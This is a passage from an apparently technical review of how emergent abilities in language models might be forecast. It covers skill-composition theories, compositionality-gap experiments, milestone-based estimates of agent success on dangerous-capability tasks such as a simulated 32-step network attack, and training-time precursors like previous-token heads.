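Arora and Goyal's proof depends on each text drawing its skills at random from the whole list. Otherwise, a model could have a low average loss and still fail completely at some skills. If skills always came in fixed bundles, a model could fail at a tenth of them and make mistakes on only a tenth of the texts. If every text mixed eight skills at random, a model that failed at a tenth of the skills would make mistakes on 57% of the texts, because only 0.9⁸, or 43%, would contain none of those skills. So under random mixing, a model that makes few mistakes overall can't be bad at many skills.

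Real text mixes skills much less evenly. Legal skills appear with other legal skills, and few documents combine them with organic chemistry. Arora and Goyal extend the theory to several separate bodies of text that share skills, such as news, science and code, but they can't predict how fast the loss will fall within each one. Their result is also weakest for rare skills, because it covers most skills weighted by how often they occur, so a rare skill can be an exception without violating the guarantee.

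The result is also a lower bound on competence. If the assumptions hold, models will be at least this good at pairs of skills after a tenfold scale-up, but they might reach that level earlier. Someone who wants warning of a dangerous combination needs to know the earliest plausible date, which the bound doesn't give.

This theory's inputs are easier to obtain than the percolation model's. It needs no list of skills, only the excess loss and a starting level of competence. A developer can estimate the excess loss by fitting a scaling law, although nobody can measure the unavoidable part of the loss from the text alone. Outsiders usually don't know even the total loss. Because the theory doesn't identify individual skills, it can't be used to predict which combination of skills will appear next.

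An early test, *Skill-Mix*, came later in 2023 from Yu and colleagues, who included Arora and Goyal. It asks a model to write a short text that uses several randomly chosen skills, and the tester can make it harder by asking for more skills at once. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four, far too many for a training set to cover, so a model that handles most randomly chosen groups must be combining skills in new ways. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite the results as evidence that the ability to combine skills emerges as models grow. This supports the direction of Arora and Goyal's theory for the models of 2023, but confirming the rate of doubling would require testing a series of models with known excess loss on larger and larger groups.

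### A network of skills that suddenly connects

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, also link texts to skills, but their theory does contain a threshold. In their theory, a model learns concepts from texts, and a larger model can hold more concepts. The model builds skills at several levels from these concepts, and each advanced skill also has prerequisites on the level below. Two skills on the same level become linked once enough training texts connect their concepts. Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine any two skills joined by a chain of links, even if no text uses both.

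If a level has S skills and each pair has a probability p of being linked, a giant connected component appears when p passes 1/S. This is a cluster containing a sizeable share of all the skills. In a level of 1,000 skills, the threshold is a probability of 0.1%, or an average of one link per skill. Above it, the share of skills in the giant component, γ, satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−pSγ).

A task that needs m skills from that level succeeds with a probability of at least γᵐ. This is the product rule again, with the chance that a skill belongs to the giant component, γ, replacing the chance of success on each skill. At an average of one link per skill, γ is zero. At 1.5 links it is 58%, so the lower bound for a task needing five skills is 7%. That bound rises to 32% at two links and 74% at three. In Nayak and Varshney's worked example, accuracy on a task that draws on a single level rises almost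 in one step as the model grows.

Most real tasks probably draw on several levels. Each level has its threshold at a different model size, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of many steps and rises more smoothly. If the skills fall into separate groups of levels, the curve has plateaus. For example, if two fifths of a task comes from fairly basic levels, two fifths from middle levels and one fifth from the most advanced, accuracy should level off near 40%, and again near 80%, before its final rise.

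Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may signal further jumps. But a curve would also flatten if the remaining questions were faulty or the training data lacked what is needed to answer them. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster would need to know which levels the unsolved questions draw on.

The framework has some outside support. Nayak and Varshney use it to derive the Chinchilla rule that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, which DeepMind had already found by experiment. But the derivation uses only the part of the theory about learning concepts from texts. The network of skills, which produces the jumps, has no comparable check. Nayak and Varshney chose 100 levels with 1,000 skills each to illustrate it, and they offer no way to count skills or levels in a real model.

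Ellis-Mohr and colleagues extend the framework to inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. They treat reasoning as a partly random search through the network of skills the model has learned. In their theory, longer reasoning can produce a jump on a task where larger models had stopped improving. Their theoretical curves match published ones in general shape, but this is weak evidence for forecasting, because reproducing a familiar shape is much easier than locating the next jump. The extension is still useful, because a forecast based on training scale alone misses any jump that comes from longer reasoning. The effect of longer reasoning can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 at different effort settings show.

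### The effect of one missing link

Near a percolation threshold, a single link can join two large clusters. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studies what happens to a model's inferences when this occurs. Rydel used linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that give ordinary neural networks much of their power, but their mathematics is simple enough that he could predict the whole course of learning.

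The networks learned facts such as "a stands in relation r to b" by giving each entity a position and each relation a displacement, so that a's position plus r's displacement should land on b. They followed two relations in a row by adding the displacements. In one experiment, the networks learned two separate grids of entities that shared the same relations. Nothing in the training data fixed where one grid lay relative to the other, so the networks correctly answered, on average, no more than one of 80 questions about pairs of entities from different grids.

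Rydel then added one fact that linked the grids. After 30,000 more passes through the data, the networks averaged between 77.8 and 80 correct answers out of 80, depending on the number of layers. Copies that continued training without the extra fact still answered almost none correctly.

With the link, only one arrangement of the grids fitted the facts, which settled all 80 answers at once. The networks still needed time to find that arrangement. The median time to reach 72 correct answers was 24,082 passes with one layer, 3,771 with two and 2,250 with three. Rydel predicted these times from the starting weights and the training facts, without fitting anything to the results. At least 95% of his predictions fell between the last test with fewer than 72 correct answers and the first with 72 or more.

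The timing depends on how strongly the facts constrain each part of the solution. In the one-layer network, the error splits into independent components, and each shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt/τ). Here t is training time, τ sets the overall speed of learning and λ measures how strongly the facts constrain that component. If λ is zero, the component never improves. The linking fact removed the one component with a λ of zero. The network learns an inference sooner when it depends mostly on components with large λ.

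A flat curve can therefore have two causes. A model may be at chance because its data don't settle the answer, so more training on the same data may not help. Or the data may settle it, but the model is still learning slowly. The scores can look the same, but Rydel can tell the cases apart because he analyses the training facts directly.

Learning the link also disturbed older knowledge. Of the 600 networks that received it, 468 began to get at least one of 24 previously learned facts wrong, and all but one of those 468 later recovered. Such setbacks cannot occur in the toy model of independent skills.

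If these results carried over to frontier models, a developer who knew that a linking fact had just entered the training data could forecast the resulting jump well in advance. But the developer would also need the full set of relevant facts and a theory of learning that covers nonlinear networks. Rydel's equations provide neither for a frontier model, and they can't predict when a missing link will appear in the training data.

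### Threshold or steady growth

Arora and Goyal call emergence slow. In their theory, the number of skills a model can combine keeps growing with scale, with no point at which combination suddenly becomes possible. Nayak and Varshney acknowledge that their account differs, and argue that real models do go through a sharp transition, when most pairs of skills on a level become combinable at around the same size.

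The theories disagree partly because they measure different things. Arora and Goyal hold the success rate fixed and ask how many skills a model can combine, whereas Nayak and Varshney track success on a given task. The theories also disagree about whether a model needs anything beyond the skills themselves to combine them. In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence at combinations follows from the falling loss. In Nayak and Varshney's, a model can have every skill on a level and still be unable to combine them because too few links join them.

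Testing the same skills in pairs and in groups of four across a series of models could help decide between the two theories. If Arora and Goyal's rate is right, groups of four should need about ten times the scale that pairs need to reach the same success rate. If Nayak and Varshney are right, both should start to improve at the same model size. For example, with an average of three links per skill, their formula gives success rates of at least 88% for pairs and 78% for groups of four.

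Steady growth at Arora and Goyal's rate also seems too slow to explain the sharpest jumps. In the table above, even a task that needs twenty skills takes a thousandfold increase in both model size and data, or about a million times the compute, to go from 1% to 60%. GPT-3's arithmetic scores climbed over a far smaller increase in scale. Either a threshold was involved, or the bottleneck skill improved much faster than the model's average loss. Average loss doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so a forecaster would have to measure the separate skills and check whether a model that has them can also combine them.

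## Does a language model that has the separate skills succeed at the combined task?

The simplest test is to give a model a whole task when it can already do each of the parts. Researchers have found that models score far below the product rule's estimate on short combinations of skills, and well above it on longer tasks that they carry out with tools.

### Two-step questions

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested language models on 18 two-step tasks. One task gives a book's title and asks for the year its author was born, so the model has to identify the author first. Others ask the model to translate the opposite of a word into Spanish, or to add 100 to a number and double the result. The researchers tested each step separately as well as the combination. The compositionality gap is the proportion of items a model got wrong in combination,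 among those where it got both steps right. The gap would be close to zero if having both skills were enough to do the combined task.

For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across the tasks, the share of items on which the model could do both steps did not correlate with the share on which it could also do the combination. Its scores on the separate steps would therefore not have helped predict which combined tasks it was good at.

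Larger models had smaller gaps. On a subset of four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, though it did not shrink between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its ordinary one, and OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed only 2,000 tokens of reasoning, and frontier models have improved greatly since, so the gap on questions this simple may now be small.

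Some of the gap may also come from the prompts. The main ones showed ten worked examples without naming the two functions, so a model had to infer that it should answer a book title with the author's birth year. A model that could identify the author and give the birth year could still fail by misinterpreting the task.

The researchers also examined the 3-billion-parameter model's internal states on items it answered correctly. They used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into the words it most resembles. When the model translated opposites into Spanish, the English opposite appeared partway through, as expected if the model finds the opposite and then translates it. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, so the model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. The logit lens can miss intermediate answers,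 but a second decoding method gave similar results.

A task that looks to a person like a combination of two skills may be a single memorised association for the model. If so, multiplying the model's scores on the two skills is the wrong way to predict its score on the combined task.

### Skills learned from examples in the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave 12 open models simple skills to learn from the prompt. In one task, an asterisk meant replacing each word with its opposite, and a hash meant swapping the two words. Given "Rich Humble" with both symbols, the model should answer "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each skill alone and usually a few of the two combined.

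The models generally got worse at combining two skills when they saw more examples of each skill separately, though more examples of the combined task helped. The average accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on combined tasks fell by 7.5% when the researchers increased the examples of each separate skill from 2 to 30. Models often applied only one of the two skills, and they were more likely to do this the more examples of that skill alone they had seen.

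Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples didn't reliably help either, because models could match a skill to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the single-skill examples as combined examples with a step missing, to show where each skill belonged. The models could already do the underlying operations, such as naming the opposite of "dry", but had trouble recognising that the new task required two of them.

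### Training a model to combine skills

Developers can train a model to combine skills, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new or only makes it use its existing abilities more reliably.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran an experiment that bears directly on the product rule. They invented 25 functions that alter a string of characters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They taught all 25 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of the functions and tested it on others.

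When the reinforcement learning used only single functions, the model's accuracy on them peaked at around 90%. By the product rule, it should then have solved 81% of problems that apply two functions in a row and 73% of those that apply three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and almost none of the three-function problems.

The researchers then trained a copy of the original model on problems with two functions, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy on three functions rose from about 5% to 30%, and on four functions from 1% to 15%, although it had never trained on problems that long. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same two-function problems barely improved accuracy on three functions. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, provided the model already had the basic skills for it.

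The model's mistakes also changed. Before this training, it often left out one of the functions or combined them incorrectly. Afterwards, 55% of its failures were errors in applying a single function, which is the kind of error the product rule accounts for. In this experiment, the bottleneck skill was the ability to combine functions, which a list of the 25 functions would not have included.

Two other studies found that practising the parts is not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had seen two-part chains in earlier fine-tuning. Otherwise,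 the same training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

The researchers note that this result is in tension with Yuan's finding that a model learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning alone. The difference may arise because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. Yuan's model could probably solve some two-function problems by luck or partial understanding, while a model that has never seen a chain may not complete one with three to five parts often enough to learn from it.

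A little practice at combining skills can help a model a lot. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves the combination. It advises developers to favour multi-step problems over exercises in a single skill.

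If developers follow that advice and add combined problems to the training, a model's score on the combined task could jump from one release to the next while its scores on the separate skills stay almost the same. Someone tracking only the separate skills would not predict the jump, and they usually couldn't learn about the added problems from the developer, because developers rarely publish what they train on.

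Testing the earlier model more heavily might not help much. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that simplifies logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model could find within 16 attempts a type of compressed solution that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. In a smaller model with fully controlled training data, new strategies appeared only if pretraining had organised the basic skills into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress. Two models with similar scores on the basic skills might therefore respond very differently to the same training.

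### Estimating success from milestones

Most dangerous tasks would take an AI agent many steps. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, read the results and continue. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 10,000 runs to see it happen. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide the task into milestones and start the agent at each one as if it had already passed the earlier ones. The estimate for the whole task is

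P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the probability of passing the second milestone after passing the first. With four milestones at 10% each, the estimate is one in 10,000, and the evaluator can expect a success at each milestone within about ten runs.

This more careful version of the product rule lets the steps differ in difficulty. It also allows for some dependence between them, because each probability depends on what came before. It does assume that the agent has to pass every milestone in the chosen order.

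*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that an agent could complete, to compare the estimates with real success rates. The tasks had between two and eight milestones and involved programming, calculation and logic puzzles. GPT-4o attempted most of them and the weaker GPT-3.5 the rest. For each task the researchers ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone, starting each later milestone from a run that had passed the previous one.

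They graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run counted only if the agent gave the correct value at every milestone, in order. Under the other, only the final answer mattered. The results for six of the tasks were:

| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones | Actual success, every milestone required | Actual success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
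| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume calculation | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales analysis | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict grading, only one of the ten actual rates fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, the actual rate was higher than the estimate for all ten tasks and outside the interval for seven.

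The cause was that agents could do things in a different order or get the final answer right without giving the expected value at a milestone. About a third of the runs on the freon task did this. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks with a natural order, so they expect the error to be larger on messier work, such as fixing several bugs, where a programmer can often start with any of them.

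This error matters for safety because an evaluator who relies on the milestones would underestimate a model's capabilities. The relative error was largest on the task the agent completed least often, where the actual success rate was 30 times the estimate. The agent succeeded in only three of 100 runs, so the true ratio could be quite different, but the method was designed to measure such rare successes.

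### Retries and shared causes

Even if the milestones are right, an agent may be able to try again after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out how much retrying changes the result in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. The effect depends on whether a failure wipes out earlier progress.

If a task has two milestones and an agent passes each on 10% of attempts, the product rule gives a 1% chance of passing both in a row. With 20 attempts, counting each try at either milestone as one, the agent has about a 16% chance of finishing if every failure sends it back to the start, and about a 61% chance if it keeps its progress.

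Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure affects what evaluators can conclude when it fails every test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, evaluators can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

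They also show how a shared cause can make the product too low. Suppose that in 30% of cases an agent happens to start with an approach that works for both milestones, and that otherwise it fails at both. Separate tests from a fresh start would give a 30% success rate for each milestone, and the product would be 9%. But the agent completes the whole task 30% of the time, because whenever it starts with the right approach it passes both milestones. Starting the second test from runs that passed the first, as Højmark's team did, can correct for this as long as the starting point preserves whatever led the agent to pass the first milestone.

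### Accuracy over many steps

On very long tasks, tiny differences in reliability have large effects. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the product rule around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If it gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it can complete a task of H steps with probability s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

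A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, almost 700. Progress in single-step accuracy would appear to slow to fractions of a percentage point while the length of task the model can complete increases tenfold.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same at every step. To test this, the researchers gave models a simple task that required no planning. Each prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% would have given it an 86% chance.

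Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, and the rest came from the models' own mistakes. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted into earlier turns, the more errors the models made on later ones. Very large models coped well with long conversations without errors, but errors in the history still affected them.

This effect can lead a forecaster to overestimate or underestimate a model's success. If a single mistake ruins the task, only the accuracy before the first mistake matters. First-turn accuracy overestimates this because it leaves out the effect of a longer conversation. An average over whole runs underestimates it, since models make extra errors after they have already failed. Those later errors matter in tasks where an agent can recover from mistakes, because each mistake makes the next more likely.

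Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. When asked to add up the values of many words at once, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model could handle no more than six words, while its reasoning model handled over 100. GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such a task is necessary for success at long real-world work but does not guarantee it. Still, a forecast based on how quickly errors build up in models that don't reason would have badly underestimated the models that do.

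### A 32-step simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated computer network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test.

The product rule can convert Opus 4.6's average into an expected completion rate. This is simple arithmetic, not an AISI finding. Suppose the steps come in a fixed order, are equally hard and independent, and a run ends at the first failure. If each step succeeds with probability p, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². This equals 16 when p is about 95.3%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then p³², or about 22%.

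So Opus 4.6 should have finished about one run in five, but it never did. How surprising this is depends on how many runs it had. With ten runs, as Mythos Preview had, the chance of no completions would be about 9%, which is low but not decisive. With 50 runs, that chance would be practically zero.

An obvious explanation is that some steps are much harder than others. If Opus 4.6 always passed the first 16 steps and always failed the next, it would average 16 and never finish. If it instead failed the first step in half its runs and completed every step in the rest, it would also average 16 but finish half the time. An average of 16 is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 50%.

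Where runs stopped would help distinguish these cases. If the steps are equally hard, about 53% of runs should end in the first half of the attack and 25% in the second, with no step standing out. If there is a hard step, many runs should end there. A forecaster could then test new models on that step alone, which would be far more informative than the average.

The budget also affects the result. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that scores at a fixed budget become less useful when performance keeps rising with more spending. An agent on a simulated network can probably retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress, so some runs may end because the budget runs out rather than because the agent is stuck. In that case the 95.3% partly reflects how much AISI was willing to spend, and a larger budget could raise the completion rate with the same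 model.

The size of the jump to Mythos Preview is also unclear. Under the same assumptions, finishing 3 runs in 10 requires a success rate of 96.3% per step, only one percentage point above the figure for Opus 4.6, and finishing 6 in 10 requires 98.4%. The samples are also small. If the two models were equally good and had ten runs each, and three runs succeeded in total, there would be about a 10% chance that all three were Mythos Preview's. With six successes, the chance that all six were Mythos Preview's would be about 0.5%, so the later result is much stronger evidence of a real difference, provided that the test conditions were the same.

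The 22% estimate was probably too high for Opus 4.6. It would still have been useful as a warning, because it implied that a complete attack was within reach, and the next step up in capability produced one. But the average would have implied the same thing even if step 17 had remained impossible for every model for years.

### Which assumptions fail

All three assumptions behind the simple product fail in some cases. On agent tasks, the assumption that there is only one route to success causes the most error. Højmark's estimates were accurate when agents had to follow the prescribed route and too low when they didn't. Two-step questions have a similar problem, since a model may have memorised the answer to the whole question.

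The assumption that every step is equally difficult is the easiest to drop, because an evaluator can measure each step separately. The assumption matters most when only an average is available, as in the AISI example. Even problems that use the same number of skills can differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and found that they learned to solve problems that split into balanced halves before those that require a long chain of operations, a difference that can't be found by counting skills.

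Estimating a task's completion rate as if its steps succeed independently can give a figure that is too low or too high. A shared cause can make several steps succeed together, which raises the actual rate, while a mistake that leads to further mistakes lowers an agent's chance of recovering.

But the largest errors on short tasks come from a fourth assumption, that a model with all the skills can also use them together. Yuan's model scored below 25% when the product rule predicted 81% because this assumption failed, and no correction for independence or difficulty would have closed that gap. Reasoning and training on combined tasks both narrow it. For a frontier model that has had plenty of both, the product of measured skills is more likely to be too low than too high, at least on tasks that can be solved in several ways. The product could still be far too high for a combination the model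 has not been trained on, so a forecaster would have to test some combinations directly to find out which case applies.

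## Does the order in which skills are learned give advance warning?

If a composite task depends on several atomic skills, a model should learn those skills first. Someone watching a training run could then treat the model learning the last skill as a warning that the composite task is next. This only works if models learn in a reliable order and there is enough time between learning the last skill and learning the composite task.

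In the formal-language experiment, the model learned grammar first and how to make inferences about unseen pairings much later. Recent studies have looked for a similar order in real language models, and for signs inside a model that an ability is about to appear.

### A shared order of learning

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They assembled 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or translating a word, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as giving the "-ing" form of "run" in capital letters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and recorded the first to exceed 80% accuracy on each task. That checkpoint usually comes after the emergence point.

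They then ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and compared the rankings. A rank correlation is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The mean correlation across all 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models learned copying and simple pronouns early, then changes of case and word form, then translation, and finally the harder reasoning tasks. Even a model trained mostly on code and one trained on ordinary text had a correlation of 0.87.

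The agreement depends on how the researchers define learning a task. When they counted a task as learned at the checkpoint where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to 0.53 for a threshold of half the best score and 0.50 for 80%. For some pairs it was close to zero. Liu and colleagues argue that such relative thresholds are misleading, because a weak model can reach half of its best score early without ever becoming good at the task. That seems right, and forecasters care about useful performance anyway. But the fixed threshold probably makes the agreement look better than it is, because all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place, so every task too hard for both models counts as agreement.

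In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task was learned no earlier than any of its parts. The suite has only 38 composites, and the paper doesn't explain where the 76 cases come from. There were 19 weak inversions, where the composite was learned before one of its parts, and three strong inversions, where it was learned before both. If the order were random, a composite with two parts would be learned last only a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance. But composites may be learned later more because they are harder than because they depend on their parts, since doing two things is usually harder than doing one.

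All three strong inversions involved picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites apply it to single words, so the simple version may be harder. The forecaster's choice of test for each part therefore matters a lot, because a part tested in an unusually hard form will seem to be learned late.

In 22 of the 76 cases the order was inverted, so a forecaster who waited for a model to learn every part before giving a warning would have been too late. The other 54 cases followed the expected order, but they may include composites that a model never learned, and a warning about one of those would have been a false alarm.

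Developers could still use the shared order as a checklist. If earlier models learned task B soon after task A, a developer whose new model has just learned A can expect it to learn B soon. But this covers only tasks that some earlier model has learned, and the jumps that most need forecasting are in tasks no model can do yet.

Nor does the order give dates. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used 17 of the same tasks to follow a model with 254 million parameters. When they trained it on formal logic before ordinary text, it reached a mean accuracy of 80% about 36 billion tokens earlier in a run of 100 billion. (They also report that the model without logic training finished at 77%, so it must have passed 80% and slipped back, or the two figures are different averages.)

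This was barely visible in the loss. Final perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, was 11.07 with the logic training and 11.18 without it. A third model, which started on patterns of nested brackets instead of logic, also finished at 11.07, but it averaged 80% accuracy on the tasks, compared with 87% for the logic model. In the OpenLLaMA checkpoints that Snell and colleagues tested, equal loss went with similar scores, but here a small change at the start of training led to different scores at the same final perplexity.

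### Estimating the curve of an untested task

Liu and colleagues also tried to work out when a model would learn a composite task, without testing the model on that task. They relied on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which found that when a prompt contains worked examples of a task, the model's internal state holds a compact representation of that task, called a function vector. Researchers can extract the vector and use it to make the model do the same task in a different context.

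To get a vector for each task, Liu and colleagues averaged the internal states over prompts that the model had answered correctly. They then left out one composite task at a time and estimated its accuracy from the scores on the other tasks:

â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t)

Here aⱼ(t) is the model's accuracy on task j at training step t. The weight wⱼ depends on the similarities between the vectors, so tasks that resemble the missing one usually get larger weights. The weights stay the same throughout the run.

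For 26 composite tasks, the estimated curves matched the real ones with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the squared correlation, so it measures whether two curves rise together but not whether they are at the same height. The mean absolute error, which measures the gap between the curves, ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The estimates got worse when Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks. The mean absolute error rose on average from about 0.105 to 0.24, while the average R² fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. The estimated curves therefore still had roughly the right shape but were at the wrong height. For the largest model, R² improved slightly while the error more than doubled.

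Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composite tasks share something their parts don't capture. That would fit Yuan's finding that combining functions is a skill of its own. A simpler explanation is that many of the composites are nearly identical, such as translating from French into English capitals and from Spanish into English capitals. Scores on one such task predict scores on the other very well, and restricting the method to simple tasks removes all of these near-duplicates.

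Whichever explanation is right, the method doesn't forecast anything, because estimating the missing score at step 10,000 requires the other tasks' scores at step 10,000. The researchers also smoothed each curve over neighbouring checkpoints, which lets later scores influence earlier ones. Each model has a single set of vectors, and the researchers don't say which checkpoint supplied it. If the vectors came from the end of training, the method used information from after the model had learned the task. Computing a task's vector also requires averaging over correct answers to that task, which isn't possible while the model still scores zero.

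The researchers also dropped tasks whose scores hardly changed, usually because models scored zero on them throughout. Most of these tasks involved reversing a word. The dropped tasks would have shown whether the method raises false alarms.

Task vectors, a model's internal representations of tasks, might not give much advance warning. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* studied a small transformer (the standard design for language models) and found that its representations of different tasks became distinct at the same time as its performance improved. A signal with that timing would confirm a jump but not predict it.

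### A component that forms first

To give advance warning, a precursor must appear before the ability itself. Researchers know of such a precursor for one ability, induction, which is the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "blue kettle" and later the word "blue", a model with this ability predicts "kettle". It finds the earlier position where the preceding word was "blue", which requires a record at each position of the word before it. The precursor is the previous-token head, which provides this record. It is an attention head, a component that moves information from one position in the text to another.

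Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the formation of this head predicts when a model learns induction. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on the same artificial language, varying only the random seed. Howe counted a run as having learned induction once repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 nats (the usual unit of loss) in two consecutive tests. The runs reached that point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

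The alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head passed a fixed level. Runs in which the head formed earlier also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm's median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the way to the jump. Howe compared it with the best possible rule based on training loss, choosing that rule's threshold with hindsight. The loss rule ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the jump.

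Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the jump fell within it in all 15 of the other runs. Earlier results for these settings were alone enough to predict a jump between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. The precursor narrowed that range to about a sixth, but only after other runs had shown how long after the precursor the jump usually came.

Two blind tests followed, with the rule fixed before the runs began. The interval contained the jump in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

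The rule failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The gap became 2.27 times as long, so a forecast of 975 steps would have been more than 1,000 steps too early. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that a proportional rule fitted better, with the jump coming at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. In a third blind test, at another learning rate, the new rule's interval contained all five jumps. But that interval ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,500, it would run from about 6,100 to 7,500, hardly narrower than the whole range across the original 30 runs. The actual ratios in the five runs were between 1.16 and 1.23, so the rule may be more precise than its interval suggests.

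Public models show the same sequence, but their checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. The OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens already had the previous-token head but couldn't yet do induction, while the model could by 21 billion tokens. Five versions of Pythia all jumped at around 2.1 billion tokens, so they provide no evidence about differences between runs.

### When the precursor forms for another reason

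Howe measured false alarms by training models that could never learn induction. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the mechanism. None of them triggered an alarm. Howe had expected some false alarms because a previous-token head might have formed anyway, but in that language a model gained nothing from such a head unless the text contained repetition.

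So Howe built a second language in which the head was useful for another reason, because the right prediction depended partly on the previous token. In ten models that couldn't learn induction, the head formed and triggered the alarm every time, which shows that the head can form without the ability following.

To fix this, Howe required both the head and a slight improvement in predicting repeated text to appear in the same test. This conjunction rule produced no false alarms in the ten blocked models. In ten others that did learn induction, it ranked the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had settled on this rule before seeing these results. Still, Howe's description of it as "certified" is too strong, because ten runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

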